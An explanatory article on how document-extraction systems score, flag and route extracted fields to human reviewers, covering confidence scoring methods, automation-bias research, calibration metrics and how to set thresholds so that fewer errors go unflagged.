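# Showing Model Confidence to Reviewers of Extracted Data, and Errors Missed in Unflagged Fields

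## How extracted fields are scored, flagged and sent to reviewers

Document extraction software turns scanned or photographed paperwork into separate data fields, such as the employer's name, the employee's bank account and the total earnings from a payslip. Commercial systems commonly give each value a confidence score, usually from 0 to 1, that indicates how likely the value is to be right. Lenders, insurers and other users can then accept high-scoring values automatically and send low-scoring ones to a person, often highlighted.

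Highlighting directs reviewers to the values most likely to be wrong. Because no score is perfect, some wrong values are not highlighted, and reviewers may check those less carefully than they would if nothing were highlighted. Whether this happens depends on reviewers' habits of attention, how the scores are produced, and what the screen shows.

### One payslip, from upload to accepted record

Amazon Web Services (AWS) describes a loan pipeline on its machine learning blog. When a mortgage applicant uploads a document such as a payslip, the pipeline classifies it into a known category and extracts the key values. It then enriches some documents, for instance by redacting personal information. Next, it checks the values against business rules and the applicant's other documents. It can also compare each value's confidence score with a threshold and send any value that falls short to a human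 reviewer.

The payslip model from UiPath, which sells automation software, extracts a dozen or so fields, including the names and addresses of employer and employee, paid days, annual leave, overtime, bank account, and total earnings and deductions. Each value has a confidence score. AWS's *Analyzing Lending Documents*, the manual for a mortgage service whose document classes include payslips, shows sample output from an employment form. One field, on whether overtime is likely to continue, has the value "Yes" and a score of 95.0 out of 100. The output also gives the value's coordinates on the page, so a review screen can show the value beside the part of the image it came from.

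Suppose a payslip shows total earnings of 3,480 and the software reads 3,430. Earnings minus deductions no longer equal net pay, so a business rule fails and the payslip goes to a reviewer whatever the field's confidence score. UiPath's *Training high performing models* calls such rules the best way by far to catch bad predictions and advises using confidence levels only as a last resort. But many payslip fields can't be checked with arithmetic. If the software reads 18 hours of overtime as 13 and nothing else in the file contradicts it, the confidence score is the only warning available.

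Suppose the threshold is 0.9, and the software scores the employee's address 0.71 and the overtime 0.97. The address gets a flag, which is a visible mark on a doubtful item. The overtime value is wrong, but it gets no flag because its score is above the threshold. This kind of mistake is called a confident error.

The confidence threshold varies between systems. UiPath's review screen uses 0.9 unless the customer sets another value. The prototype in *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis* (2026), which extracts data from insurance claims, uses 0.7, and at that setting even the doubtful address would pass. The two figures are not really comparable, because models distribute their scores differently. According to UiPath, some models almost always return scores between 0.9 and 1, while others use much more of the scale, so a customer has to reassess the threshold after any major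 change of model.

The reviewer opens the payslip image beside its extracted fields, corrects the address and saves. UiPath's *Classic Validation Station*, the guide to one such screen, describes a button that confirms every value not yet confirmed manually and saves the document. If the reviewer saves with that button, the 13 hours of overtime are recorded as confirmed even if nobody looked at them. A confirmation in the stored data is therefore weak evidence that a person checked the value.

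### Where a score comes from

In older systems, optical character recognition (OCR), which turns an image into text, scores each character, and the software combines these scores into one for the field. *Identification of unconfident characters*, from Tungsten Automation's manual for its Kofax extraction software, gives the example of the ZIP code 21534, whose digits score 45%, 78%, 56%, 34% and 95%. The field takes the lowest score, 34%. With a threshold of 50%, only the digits 2 and 3 go to a correction screen.

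Taking the minimum is less cautious than it looks. Even if the character scores were true probabilities, 34% would be the highest possible chance that the whole code is correct, since one wrong digit makes it wrong. If errors in the digits were independent, the chance would be the product of the five scores, about 6%. Longer fields make this worse. A ten-digit account number with every digit at 95% gets a field score of 95%, but if errors were independent, all ten digits would be right only about 60% of the time.

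A character score also covers transcription only. Software can read "3,430" correctly but take it from the wrong column, for example by extracting the year's total instead of the month's. For custom models, Microsoft's *Interpret and improve accuracy and confidence scores* recommends checking both the field score, which concerns the value's position on the page, and the word score, which concerns its transcription. Since the November 2024 version of the interface, the field score for these models has included the word scores.

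Many newer systems use a large language model for the extraction, and there a score can come from at least four places.

Scoring a field from the model's token probabilities takes the least extra computation. A language model writes its answer in tokens, pieces of text often shorter than a word, and computes a probability for each. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) gives a common way to combine them, the geometric mean. For m tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₘ, the score is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m). Unlike the Kofax rule, which keeps the score of the worst character, the geometric mean lets high probabilities partly offset a low one, so an amount made of three tokens at 0.99, 0.99 and 0.50 scores about 0.79. Some models don't provide token probabilities. Goh and Mueller (2026), in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs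 and Data Extraction*, note that Anthropic's models and certain reasoning models from OpenAI and Google do not expose them. In a forum post, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a user reports getting none from either model, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash returned them.

Developers can instead ask the model for the probability that its answer is right, either along with the answer or in a second prompt that repeats the question and answer. *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models* (2025) lists variants, including one that asks for words instead of numbers. Asking the model requires no access to its internals, but the confidence it states tends to be too high, according to earlier work cited in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models* (2025).

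To score a field by agreement across repeated runs, the system extracts it n times and takes the share of runs that gave the most frequent value, so four matching answers out of five score 0.8. Five runs allow only a handful of different scores, and *Beyond Logprobs* (Kumar, 2026) gives this as the reason the method does badly at sorting fields for review. A wrong value can also get a perfect score if the model misreads a smudged digit the same way in all five runs.

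The remaining source is a separate classifier or checking model. Kumar, of the financial software company Perfios, has a language model read each document twice, once to find each field by name and once to list whatever values stand out on the page. A classifier then uses 40 measurements, including token probabilities, OCR scores, image sharpness around the value and agreement between the two readings, to estimate the probability that the extraction is right. Kumar argues for using measurements from outside the language model because many errors start on the paper, and a model can transcribe garbled OCR text with high token probabilities throughout.

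Goh and Mueller, of the software company Cleanlab, use a second language model to check the extracted fields and average its results over five differently worded prompts. In their example, a model extracts the amount 1530.50 and the impossible date February 31 from an invoice for $1,530.00 dated February 12, 2024. The checker scores the date 0.03 and the amount 0.16, compared with 0.99 for the vendor and 0.98 for the currency. The score for the whole document is based partly on a harmonic mean, n / (1/S₁ + … + 1/Sₙ), which the lowest field scores dominate. For these four fields, the harmonic mean is about 0.10, while the ordinary average is 0.54.

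### What the reviewer sees

Review screens display these scores in different ways, and some show one for every field. UiPath's classic screen shows a percentage next to each extracted value and colours it: red below 50%, yellow from 50% to 85%, light green from 86% to 99% and green at 100%. Reviewers can also filter the fields by score. The misread overtime, at 0.97, would appear in light green, so the reviewer would get no warning and would also see a colour that suggests the value is fine. UiPath says that customers should use the scores "only for guidance purposes".

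Other screens mark only the low scores. Tungsten Automation's *Correct single characters* explains that the Kofax software highlights a field's uncertain characters in yellow and automatically loads the next one once the reviewer has typed a correction. IBM's *Overriding the default confidence value on specific fields* describes a similar display in Datacap, which shows doubtful characters in red and lets customers set the threshold for each field. On such screens, an error with a high confidence score looks like any other text, and in Kofax the automatic jump also takes the reviewer past it.

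A stricter design shows reviewers only the low-scoring fields. This is the simplest form of routing, in which the scores determine what a person reviews, whether or not the person sees the scores. AWS's *Amazon Textract features* recommends setting a threshold, accepting the values above it automatically and sending the rest for human review. UiPath's compact review screen has an option to hide every field without a flagged issue. Issues include broken business rules, values in the wrong format, and unconfirmed values that fall below either the extraction threshold or the OCR threshold. Confirming all values also confirms the hidden fields, so the reviewer approves data that the screen did not show.

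Systems can also route whole pages to reviewers. IBM's *Page status* describes a rule that marks any page with a validation error or a character scored below 8. Datacap can then display only the marked pages. The reviewer sees the unflagged fields on a marked page along with the doubtful one, and has at least a chance to notice an error in them.

The fourth design is full review with the scores hidden. The reviewer compares every field with the image, with no hint about which might be wrong. Of the screens mentioned here, UiPath's compact view comes closest, because it shows a score only when the reviewer hovers over a circle beside the value, though it still flags fields and can filter them. Full review takes the most labour, but it also provides the unmarked baseline, the same review task done without scores or flags, which is needed to tell whether flags helped or hurt.

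### Calibration and discrimination

Vendors disagree about what a confidence score means. Microsoft says a prediction scored 0.95 is likely to be correct 19 times out of 20. UiPath writes that its confidence levels "are NOT true probability estimates" and suggests treating them as a measure of how familiar the input is to the model. Microsoft is claiming that its scores are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the values are correct. For example, about 90% of values scored 0.9 would be correct. Discrimination is a separate property that measures how well the scores separate correct values from incorrect ones, whether or not the scores are calibrated.

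A system can be well calibrated and still fail to separate right values from wrong ones, or the reverse. Suppose a system gives every field a score of 0.96 and is right 96% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its scores can't help reviewers find the 40 errors in a batch of 1,000 fields. A threshold of 0.96 or lower flags nothing, and any higher threshold flags all 1,000 fields. Suppose another system makes the same 40 errors but scores every right value 0.60 and every wrong value 0.55. It is badly calibrated, since the values scored 0.60 are always right and those scored 0.55 never are, but a threshold of 0.58 flags exactly the 40 errors.

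A common measure of discrimination is the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly picked correct value has a higher score than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. For calibration, researchers often use the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the values into bins by score, find the gap in each bin between the average score and the share of correct values, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size. The system that always gives 0.96 has an AUC of 0.5 and an ECE of 0, while the other has an AUC of 1 and an ECE of about 0.41.

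Kumar reports a case in which calibration improved but discrimination hardly changed. On a test set of 267 invoice fields, the classifier had an AUC of 0.928 and an ECE of 0.199. After isotonic regression, which maps raw scores to observed frequencies without reversing their order, the ECE fell to 0.034 and the AUC was 0.926. The test set is small, but the pattern follows from the method, because a correction that keeps the order of the scores cannot make them better at separating correct fields from incorrect ones. On a review screen, flags depend on discrimination, while calibration matters to anyone who draws a conclusion from the score itself.

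### A batch with 16 confident errors

In another example, a batch again has 1,000 fields, 40 of them with wrong values, but the system is decent, though imperfect, at telling wrong values from correct ones. It flags 100 fields at the chosen threshold.

| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 24 | 76 | 100 |
| Unflagged | 16 | 884 | 900 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 extracted fields are flagged, and 24 of the 40 wrong values are among them. Flag recall, the share of all wrong values that carry a flag, is 24/40, or 60%. Flag precision, the share of flagged values that are wrong, is 24/100, or 24%, so a reviewer finds an error in about one of every four flagged fields. The error rate among unflagged fields is 16/900, or about 1.8%, so a reviewer who checks them finds about one error per 56 fields and often checks many in a row without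 finding any.

The catch rate is the share of wrong values that the reviewer finds. A reviewer who finds every error in the flagged fields but checks no others has a catch rate of 60%, equal to the flag recall, and leaves 16 errors in the data. A reviewer can exceed that rate only by also checking unflagged fields.

Overreliance and automation bias are terms from research on people and automation that describe how reviewers fall short. Reliance means accepting the system's output as one's own answer. Relying on the system for the 884 right values in the unflagged group does no harm and saves a lot of time, but accepting one of the 16 wrong ones is overreliance. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking for oneself, and it can lead to overreliance.

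In the data, accepting a wrong value is easy to confuse with a tendency to rely on the flags. A reviewer who saves a wrong overtime value of 13 hours may have compared it with the image and misread the same smudged digit. People also miss errors on screens with no flags. To attribute missed errors to the display, one has to compare how often reviewers catch unflagged errors with how often they catch the same errors in the unmarked baseline. The flags help the reviewer find 24 of the 40 errors and leave the other 16 unmarked.

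## Why marking some fields can change how the rest are checked

A reviewer who knows that the software flags doubtful values can infer something from a missing flag as well as from a flag. In the example batch, 4% of all values are wrong, compared with 24% of flagged values and about 1.8% of unflagged ones. Checking unflagged values a little less carefully is therefore reasonable, but reviewers may relax more than these numbers justify, or for reasons unrelated to them. Most of the theory on this comes from research on alarms, much of it in aviation.

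### Responding to an alarm and to silence

Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes compliance with a warning system, which means acting when there is an alarm, from reliance on it, which means not taking precautions when there is none. Reliance in this sense is narrower than accepting a system's output as one's own answer, because it concerns only what people do when there is no alarm. On a review screen, it corresponds to leaving an unflagged value unchecked. The distinction appeared earlier in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), which also found that people made poor use of a warning system's information whether or not it was valid.

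If people's responses to alarms and to silence were independent, each would depend on one kind of error. False alarms would make people slower to act on an alarm, and missed events would make them watch more closely during silence. Similarly, document reviewers would respond less to flags if many flagged fields turned out to be correct, and they would check unflagged fields more closely if the model often made errors in fields it was confident about.

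Dixon and Wickens, in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, had participants fly a simulated drone, search for targets and monitor the aircraft's systems with an imperfect alarm. Misses affected only what participants did while the alarm was silent, but false alarms seemed to affect both that and how they responded when it sounded. The measures were too weak to confirm this, so Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, ran a more sensitive experiment. Thirty-two students tracked a drifting target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in 40 of the 80 trials.

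One group had no alarm, and another had a perfect one. The third group's alarm sounded for only 8 of the 40 failures but never falsely, a flag recall of 20% and a flag precision of 100%. The fourth group's alarm sounded for all 40 failures but also in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure, so its recall was 100% and its precision 56%. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

Participants with the miss-prone alarm caught 95% of the failures it missed. But this vigilance made their tracking worse than the perfect-alarm group's and led them to report a failure in 18% of the trials in which nothing was wrong and the alarm was silent.

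False alarms slowed students' responses to real failures and apparently made them less willing to rely on the alarm's silence. The false-alarm group's alarm never missed a failure, so they could have ignored the gauge and concentrated on the joystick while the alarm was silent. But they tracked worse during silence than the students with the perfect alarm, which suggests that they kept checking the gauge. When the alarm sounded correctly, they took 1.69 seconds to respond, compared with 0.41 seconds for the students with the perfect alarm.

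Dixon and colleagues suggest that salience may explain this. People notice a false alarm at once but may notice a miss only later, if at all, and they may lose trust in the whole system without separating its two kinds of error. Document reviewers get even less information about misses than the participants did, because the screen in the experiment flashed after every trial to show whether the response was right. A reviewer sees all 76 false flags in the batch but learns about a confident error only by finding it or from a later complaint. The 95% catch rate came from people who expected most failures to go unannounced, and it would be optimistic to expect the same from a reviewer who has never seen the software's miss rate.

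False flags could still help if they make reviewers suspicious of everything on the screen, including the unflagged fields. But in the experiment, the students' alarm sounded or stayed silent about the same gauge. On a review screen, reviewers must divide the same few minutes between flagged and unflagged fields, so time spent on 76 false flags isn't available for the other 900 fields. The experiment can't show which effect would be larger.

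### Alarms with more than two levels

An alarm that is either on or off has a single threshold. If the threshold is low, most alarms are false, and if it is high, the alarm misses more events. Wiczorek and Manzey write that operators cope with many false alarms either by ignoring alarms, which harms safety, or by cross-checking all of them, which reduces productivity. In 1988 Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz proposed likelihood alarms, which have several levels to indicate how probable the event is.

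UiPath's four colours are a display of this kind, and the Kofax highlight has two levels. Suppose 300 fields in the example batch were marked amber as a middle level, and they contained 12 of the 16 confident errors. Reviewers would then find an error in about one in 4 red fields, one in 25 amber fields and one in 150 unmarked fields. They could divide their effort more sensibly than with a single flag, and 36 of the 40 errors would be in marked fields. The remaining 4 would be harder to find than before, because the unmarked fields would look even safer.

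This only works if people respond differently to each level. According to Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, earlier experiments found that three-level alarms outperformed two-level ones with a low threshold, because people had more distinct responses and were better at telling true alerts from false ones. They also suggest that people faced with four levels may simplify the task by treating the two lower levels alike and the two upper levels alike. A reviewer who did this on UiPath's screen would check the red and yellow values and let both shades of green pass, including the misread overtime value at 0.97. However, in *Integrating Imperfect Automated Aids into Multi-Task Situations*, Colcombe (2005) found in experiments with a cockpit traffic display that graded "likelihood" alerts did not make up for the drawbacks of a lower alert threshold.

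### Complacency and automation bias as problems of attention

Research on alarms examines how well people use the absence of an alarm as information, and a related line of research examines where their attention goes. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed studies of complacency, which means monitoring an automated system less closely than it deserves, and automation bias. Researchers had usually treated the two problems separately, but Parasuraman and Manzey's model explains both through attention. Complacency occurs when people have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention.

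In document review, correcting flagged fields is manual work of this kind. The reviewer has to find the right place in the image, read it and type a new value, while the unflagged fields require no action. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, found the same competition for attention in pilots' eye movements. An aid that missed failures drew the pilots' gaze away from a surveillance task.

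Automation bias can lead to errors of omission, where a person fails to act because an automated aid gave no warning, and errors of commission, where a person follows the aid's wrong advice. When extraction software is confident in a wrong value, it can lead a reviewer into both, because it supplies the value and leaves it unflagged.

### Three causes that produce the same misses

Attentional narrowing means that reviewers check flagged fields more closely at the expense of unflagged ones. It is measured as the drop in the share of errors they catch in unflagged fields, compared with when no fields are marked. At least three causes can produce that drop, and they call for different remedies.

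Reviewers may check unflagged fields less because they are using limited time well. Suppose a reviewer has time to check only 300 of the 1,000 fields and finds every error in them. Without flags, a random selection of 300 fields would contain about 12 errors. With flags, the reviewer can check all 100 flagged fields and 200 others, and find about 27.6. The catch rate for unflagged errors falls from 30% to 22%, but the total number of errors found more than doubles. This is attentional narrowing by definition, but reviewers should not be discouraged from it.

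A conspicuous mark may also attract attention regardless of what it means. Yellow characters on a white page catch the eye, and a screen that jumps to the next yellow character makes it even harder to look elsewhere. Dixon and colleagues warn designers that operators may respond more to how conspicuous information is than to its consequences. If this is why reviewers miss errors in unmarked fields, a less conspicuous mark could help even if the confidence scores stay the same.

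Or reviewers may believe that the software has already checked the unflagged values. They would then glance at these values or skip them, even with plenty of time. The belief is partly right, since unflagged values in the batch are wrong less than half as often as values in general, but reviewers are mistaken if they treat the 1.8% error rate as zero. If this belief is the cause, telling reviewers how many errors are in unflagged fields should help. It would do little if the cause is that bright colours draw their attention to the flagged fields.

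Comparing screens with and without flags can't by itself separate these causes, because they all predict that reviewers will catch fewer errors in unflagged fields. The most informative addition is a page where flagging is switched on but no field is flagged. It has no flags to draw reviewers' attention or take up their time. If reviewers still catch fewer errors there than on the same page with flagging switched off, they are drawing a conclusion from the lack of flags. Each page needs its own time allowance. Otherwise, reviewers could sensibly rush through the page without flags to save time for the next.

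| Change to the task | If the cause is limited time | If it is a salient mark | If it is belief in a prior check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging is on, but the page has no flags | No fall | No fall | Fall remains |
| Flags are random, and reviewers know it | No fall | Fall remains | No fall |
| Reviewers have as much time as they want | No fall | Fall may remain | Fall remains |

Real reviewers may well check unflagged fields less for a mixture of reasons. A reviewer short of time has a good reason to start with the flagged fields, and may then stop early because the rest seem safe.

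In 1959, the psychologist J. A. Easterbrook argued that emotional arousal, including stress, reduces the range of cues people use, and that they lose peripheral cues before central ones. A stressed reviewer might attend to the income and overlook the pay date even if neither had a flag. Attentional narrowing as defined here is different because it needs no stress, and the neglected field may be the most important one on the page. Both kinds of narrowing can occur together when a reviewer works to a deadline. An experiment therefore has to apply the same deadline with and without flags, so that any effect of stress is present in both conditions.

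### When flags help overall

Even a harmful loss of attention to unflagged fields can be worth accepting if flags help enough with the flagged ones. Let r be the flag recall. Suppose flags raise the catch rate for flagged errors by G and lower it for unflagged errors by L, both measured against the unmarked baseline. Of all errors, a share r gains G and a share 1 − r loses L, so the overall catch rate changes by

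r × G − (1 − r) × L.

Flags help when this is positive, which means that rG > L − rL. Moving the terms with r to one side gives r(G + L) > L, and so

r > L / (G + L).

The right-hand side is the break-even flag recall. Flag recall in the example batch is 60%. We can compare a mild and a severe loss of attention, assuming reviewers catch 80% of both groups of errors when the screen has no marks.

| Screen | Catch rate, 24 flagged errors | Catch rate, 16 unflagged errors | Errors caught | Break-even recall |
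|---|---|---|---|---|
| No flags | 80% | 80% | 32.0 | |
| Flags, mild loss | 90% | 70% | 32.8 | 50% |
| Flags, severe loss | 90% | 30% | 26.4 | 83% |

With the mild loss, G and L are both 10 points and the break-even recall is 50%. The flags help, but they reduce missed errors by less than one per thousand fields. With the severe loss, L is 50 points, and the software would need to flag more than 83% of all errors to match a screen without marks.

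The baseline catch rate doesn't appear in the formula, but it limits G. Reviewers who already catch 80% of errors can gain at most 20 points on flagged errors but can lose up to 80 points on unflagged ones. At a flag recall of 60%, the full 20-point gain offsets a loss of only 30 points on unflagged errors. Careless reviewers have more to gain. If they catch 50% of errors without flags, checking only the flagged fields, and checking them perfectly, would raise their catch rate to 60%. For reviewers who start at 80%, the same habit would lower the catch rate by 20 points.

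A company could increase recall by raising the threshold to flag more fields. But many of the new flags would be false, and reviewers might respond to them differently. The company would then need to measure G and L again, because values measured at one threshold might not apply at another.

Errors also differ in cost. A misread monthly income can change a lending decision, while a misspelt street name may have no consequences. If an unflagged error costs k times as much as a flagged one on average, the condition becomes

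r > kL / (G + kL).

With the mild loss and k = 2, the break-even recall rises from 50% to 67%. The batch's recall of 60% is now too low, even though reviewers catch more errors with the flags than without them. With the severe loss, flags would do harm even if unflagged errors were half as serious as flagged ones, since the break-even recall would still be 71%.

These formulas count only missed errors. A flag can also lead a reviewer to change a correct value, and 76 of the flagged values in this batch are correct. A single wrong change among them would more than cancel the 0.8 extra errors caught in the mild case. Flags can also save time, and a company might accept a slightly lower catch rate for much faster review, but it needs to know the size of the loss to make that choice.

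### Reliance and the quality of the final record

Studies often report the share of a system's output that people accept, or how accurate their final answers are. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) shows why neither figure is enough. Its framework covers decisions with two possible answers and separates the amount of reliance, which is the share of recommendations people accept, from its quality, which depends on whether they accept the right ones. If a system is right 70% of the time and people accept 70% of its recommendations, their final accuracy can range from 40%, if they override only right recommendations, to 100%, if they override only wrong ones. The framework scores the quality of reliance from 0 to 1 by where their accuracy falls between the worst and best possible at that level of acceptance.

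They illustrate this with two hypothetical changes to the same system. At first, people can't tell good advice from bad, accept half of it and are right 50% of the time. Both changes raise their accuracy to 60%. After the first change, people accept only 30% of the recommendations, all of them correct. After the second, they accept 90%, and all the recommendations they override are correct. People therefore catch all of the system's mistakes after the first change and none after the second.

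In document extraction, accuracy is an even less sensitive measure because most values are right to begin with. The software in the example batch is 96% accurate. If reviewers correct every error they catch and leave the right values alone, the final record is 99.2% accurate without flags and 98.6% accurate with flags and the severe loss of attention. Accuracy falls by only 0.6 percentage points, but the number of remaining errors rises by 70%, from 8 to 13.6.

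The framework needs two adjustments for this use. First, it must account for failed corrections. When a decision has only two possible answers, rejecting the wrong one gives the right one, but a reviewer who notices a wrong account number can still mistype the correction. Second, it must separate flagged errors from unflagged ones. Suppose flags raise the catch rate in the batch from 80% to 100% for flagged errors and lower it from 80% to 50% for unflagged ones. Reviewers still catch 32 errors, so the amount of reliance, its quality and the final accuracy all stay the same. But the number of unflagged errors left in the record rises from 3.2 to 8. If those are the expensive ones, the company is worse off, and only separate catch rates would show it.

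### What a valid test has to compare

A test of attentional narrowing must compare a screen with flags to one without, using the same documents and time allowance. The documents must contain both flagged errors and unflagged errors that the model made with high confidence. If every planted error has a flag, the test can measure only G, and the flags will almost certainly look useful.

The same errors also have to appear both with and without flags. Comparing flagged errors with confident ones on the marked screen alone can't isolate the effect of the flags. Confident errors may be harder to see in the first place, since whatever misled the software can mislead the reviewer too. Suppose reviewers catch 95% of flagged errors and 60% of confident ones, a gap of 35 points. If they catch 62% of the same confident errors without flags, attentional narrowing accounts for only 2 of those points.

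No reviewer should see the same error twice, because remembering it would make it easier to catch the second time. One solution is to divide the documents into two sets. Half of the reviewers see the first set with flags and the second without, and the other half see the reverse. Researchers should also record how often reviewers change correct values, since a person who changes everything that looks slightly odd will catch many errors but also create new ones.

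The share of wrong values matters too. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, half of the trials contained a failure, whereas only 4% of the fields in the example batch are wrong. People who constantly find errors have little reason to relax their checking, so a test with many planted errors may underestimate the loss. However, a test with realistic error rates needs many reviewers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 70% at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about 290 observations of confident errors per condition, by the standard formula for comparing two proportions. With 16 confident errors in the batch, about 18 reviewers would have to read all 1,000 fields in each condition, and somewhat more in practice because reviewers differ in skill.

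## How often extraction systems are confidently wrong

Flags help overall only if they mark enough of the wrong values, so the number of confident errors matters as much as reviewers' habits. The example batch has an assumed 16 confident errors among 900 unflagged fields, a rate of 1.8%. In studies from 2026, the error rate among values above the confidence threshold ranges from about 1% to more than 25%, depending on the documents, the scoring method and the threshold.

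### Errors that pass the threshold

OpenAI's GPT-4o got about 71 of 267 invoice fields (26.6%) wrong in Kumar's test set, which was taken from the public DocILE collection. For every one of those errors, both the average token probability and the model's stated confidence were above 0.5. A review screen that used either score to flag fields below 0.5 would have shown no flags.

Kumar's classifier, ExtractConf, did much better, but its headline accuracy is inconsistent with the test results. Kumar reports 99.1% accuracy for the 80% of fields with the highest scores, which would be about 214 fields. GPT-4o got only about 196 fields right in the whole test set, so accuracy in the top 80% could not have exceeded 92%. An accuracy of 99.1% is possible for at most 198 fields, or 74% of the set, with two of them wrong. Because that sample is small, two errors would still be compatible with a true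 error rate of up to about 3%.

Kumar also ran the classifier, without retraining it, on 828 fields from CORD, a public set of receipts, where about 94 values were wrong. At a threshold of 0.5, the published results imply that about 31 of those errors went unflagged, a flag recall of 67%. Kumar then recalibrated the scores on CORD, which cut the calibration error from 0.237 to 0.025 and hardly changed how well the scores separated right values from wrong ones. But recalibration also raised many scores, so a customer who kept the threshold at 0.5 would have lost most of the useful flags. About 81 errors would have gone unflagged, and flag recall would have fallen to 14%.

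Setting a high threshold doesn't make a model's stated confidence reliable either. In *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, a study from the Singapore bank OCBC, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite extract fields from real invoices, synthetic invoices and advertising order forms. Between 52% and 64% of the extracted values were right, and the AUC of the models' stated confidence was only 0.55 to 0.74. The study describes four wrong values with a stated confidence of at least 0.90. Gemini took the issue date of a broadcast confirmation from a print time stamp in the footer, with a confidence of 0.995. Qwen gave the name of the person requesting a purchase as the vendor's name, with a confidence of 0.90. Both values are clearly printed on the page, so a reviewer who only checks that they appear somewhere in the image will accept them.

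Jin and colleagues catch such errors with a separate scoring model. It uses the legibility of the print, the position of the value compared with similar past documents, and checks such as whether a second extraction model returns the same value. This raised the AUC above 0.90 on all three datasets. The footer date scored 0.083, because issue dates rarely sit in the footer. The position check is weakest on a layout the system has never seen, where it can only use the field's usual position across all documents.

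The insurance-claims study, *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis*, found that experts agreed with more than 95% of the values that GPT-4o mini scored above 0.85, and with about 85% of those it scored between 0.70 and 0.85. The prototype's threshold is 0.7, so values in the lower band are not flagged, although experts disagreed with about one in seven of them.

These percentages rest on weak evidence. The study used 20 synthetic claims with documents written by a language model, and it does not report how many values were in either band. The experts were two pharmacists who rated the model's output on a five-point scale, so they saw its answer before forming their own view. Their ratings differed by two points or more in 38 of 200 cases, and their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was a moderate 0.53. Many of the variables, such as litigation risk, are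 also judgements, so disagreeing with an expert about them is different from misreading a number on a payslip.

### Calibration error and the Brier score

Anyone who reads a score of 0.95 as a 5% chance of error depends on calibration. As a formula, the expected calibration error (ECE) is

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − average scoreₘ|,

where nₘ is the number of values in score bin m and N is the total. The Brier score skips the bins and averages the squared distance between each score pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right value and 0 for a wrong one:

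Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)².

Lower is better for both. Suppose a payslip has ten values. Eight have a score of 0.95, and seven of those are right. Two have a score of 0.60, and one of those is right. In the upper bin, accuracy is 0.875 and the gap is 0.075. In the lower bin, accuracy is 0.5 and the gap is 0.10. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.075 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.08.

For the Brier score, each correct value at 0.95 adds 0.0025 and the wrong one adds 0.9025. The two values at 0.60 add 0.16 and 0.36. The total is 1.44, which divided by the ten values gives a score of 0.144. The single confident error accounts for 63% of the total, whereas the ECE averages it with the other values in its bin.

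The two measures can therefore rank scoring methods differently, as they do in Kumar's results on the DocILE invoices:

| Score | AUC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 0.705 | 0.245 | 0.253 |
| Model's stated confidence | 0.692 | 0.163 | 0.213 |
| Agreement over five runs | 0.744 | 0.075 | 0.183 |
| ExtractConf | 0.928 | 0.199 | 0.136 |
| ExtractConf, recalibrated (isotonic) | 0.926 | 0.034 | 0.094 |

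Agreement over five runs has a far better ECE than ExtractConf does before recalibration, but a worse Brier score, because it is worse at separating right values from wrong ones. A system that gave every field the same score of 0.734, the overall accuracy, would have a Brier score of about 0.195. Token probability and stated confidence both had worse Brier scores than that.

Both measures are averages, so a good overall result can hide a badly scored field type. Suppose a system scores 1,000 values at exactly 0.9 and 900 of them are right, so the ECE is 0. Of those values, 800 are amounts, which are 95% right, and 200 are addresses, which are 70% right. Calculated separately, the ECE is 0.05 for amounts and 0.20 for addresses. The Brier score is 0.09 overall, 0.05 for amounts and 0.25 for addresses. A threshold of 0.9 flags none of the values, and 60 of the 100 confident errors are in the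 addresses, which make up only a fifth of the values.

Kumar found such a pattern, with confidence well calibrated for numeric fields but too high for free text. On a payslip, names and addresses would then be at greater risk of confident errors than pay. Lonkar (2026) warns that ECE can hide such differences and recommends reporting calibration separately for each category of document and each level of importance. That paper, *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, is theoretical and includes no experiments.

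### Setting a threshold to bound the error rate

A company that accepts unflagged values automatically cares most about selective risk, the error rate among accepted fields, which is 1.8% in the example batch. To keep it below a target α, the company takes a calibration set, a sample of fields whose true values it knows, and looks for the lowest threshold t at which

(1 + wrong values scoring t or more) / (1 + all values scoring t or more) ≤ α.

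The added 1s make the rule cautious with small samples. With α at 10%, the rule needs at least nine fields before it accepts anything, even if all of them are correct. If the example batch were the calibration set, its threshold would give 17/901, or 1.9%, which meets a 2% target but not a 1% target. Lowering the threshold lets the system accept more fields, so companies have to report the share accepted along with the risk.

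This rule controls the error rate only on average over many possible calibration sets. A stricter method, Learn-Then-Test, limits the chance that a lucky calibration set makes an unsafe threshold look safe. It assumes each candidate threshold is unsafe unless there is strong evidence otherwise. Suppose 100 calibration fields score above a candidate threshold and 4 of them are wrong. If the true error rate were 10%, 4 or fewer errors would occur only about 2% of the time, so the company can be fairly confident that the rate is lower. The method also corrects for testing many thresholds, which makes it more likely that an unsafe one passes by chance.

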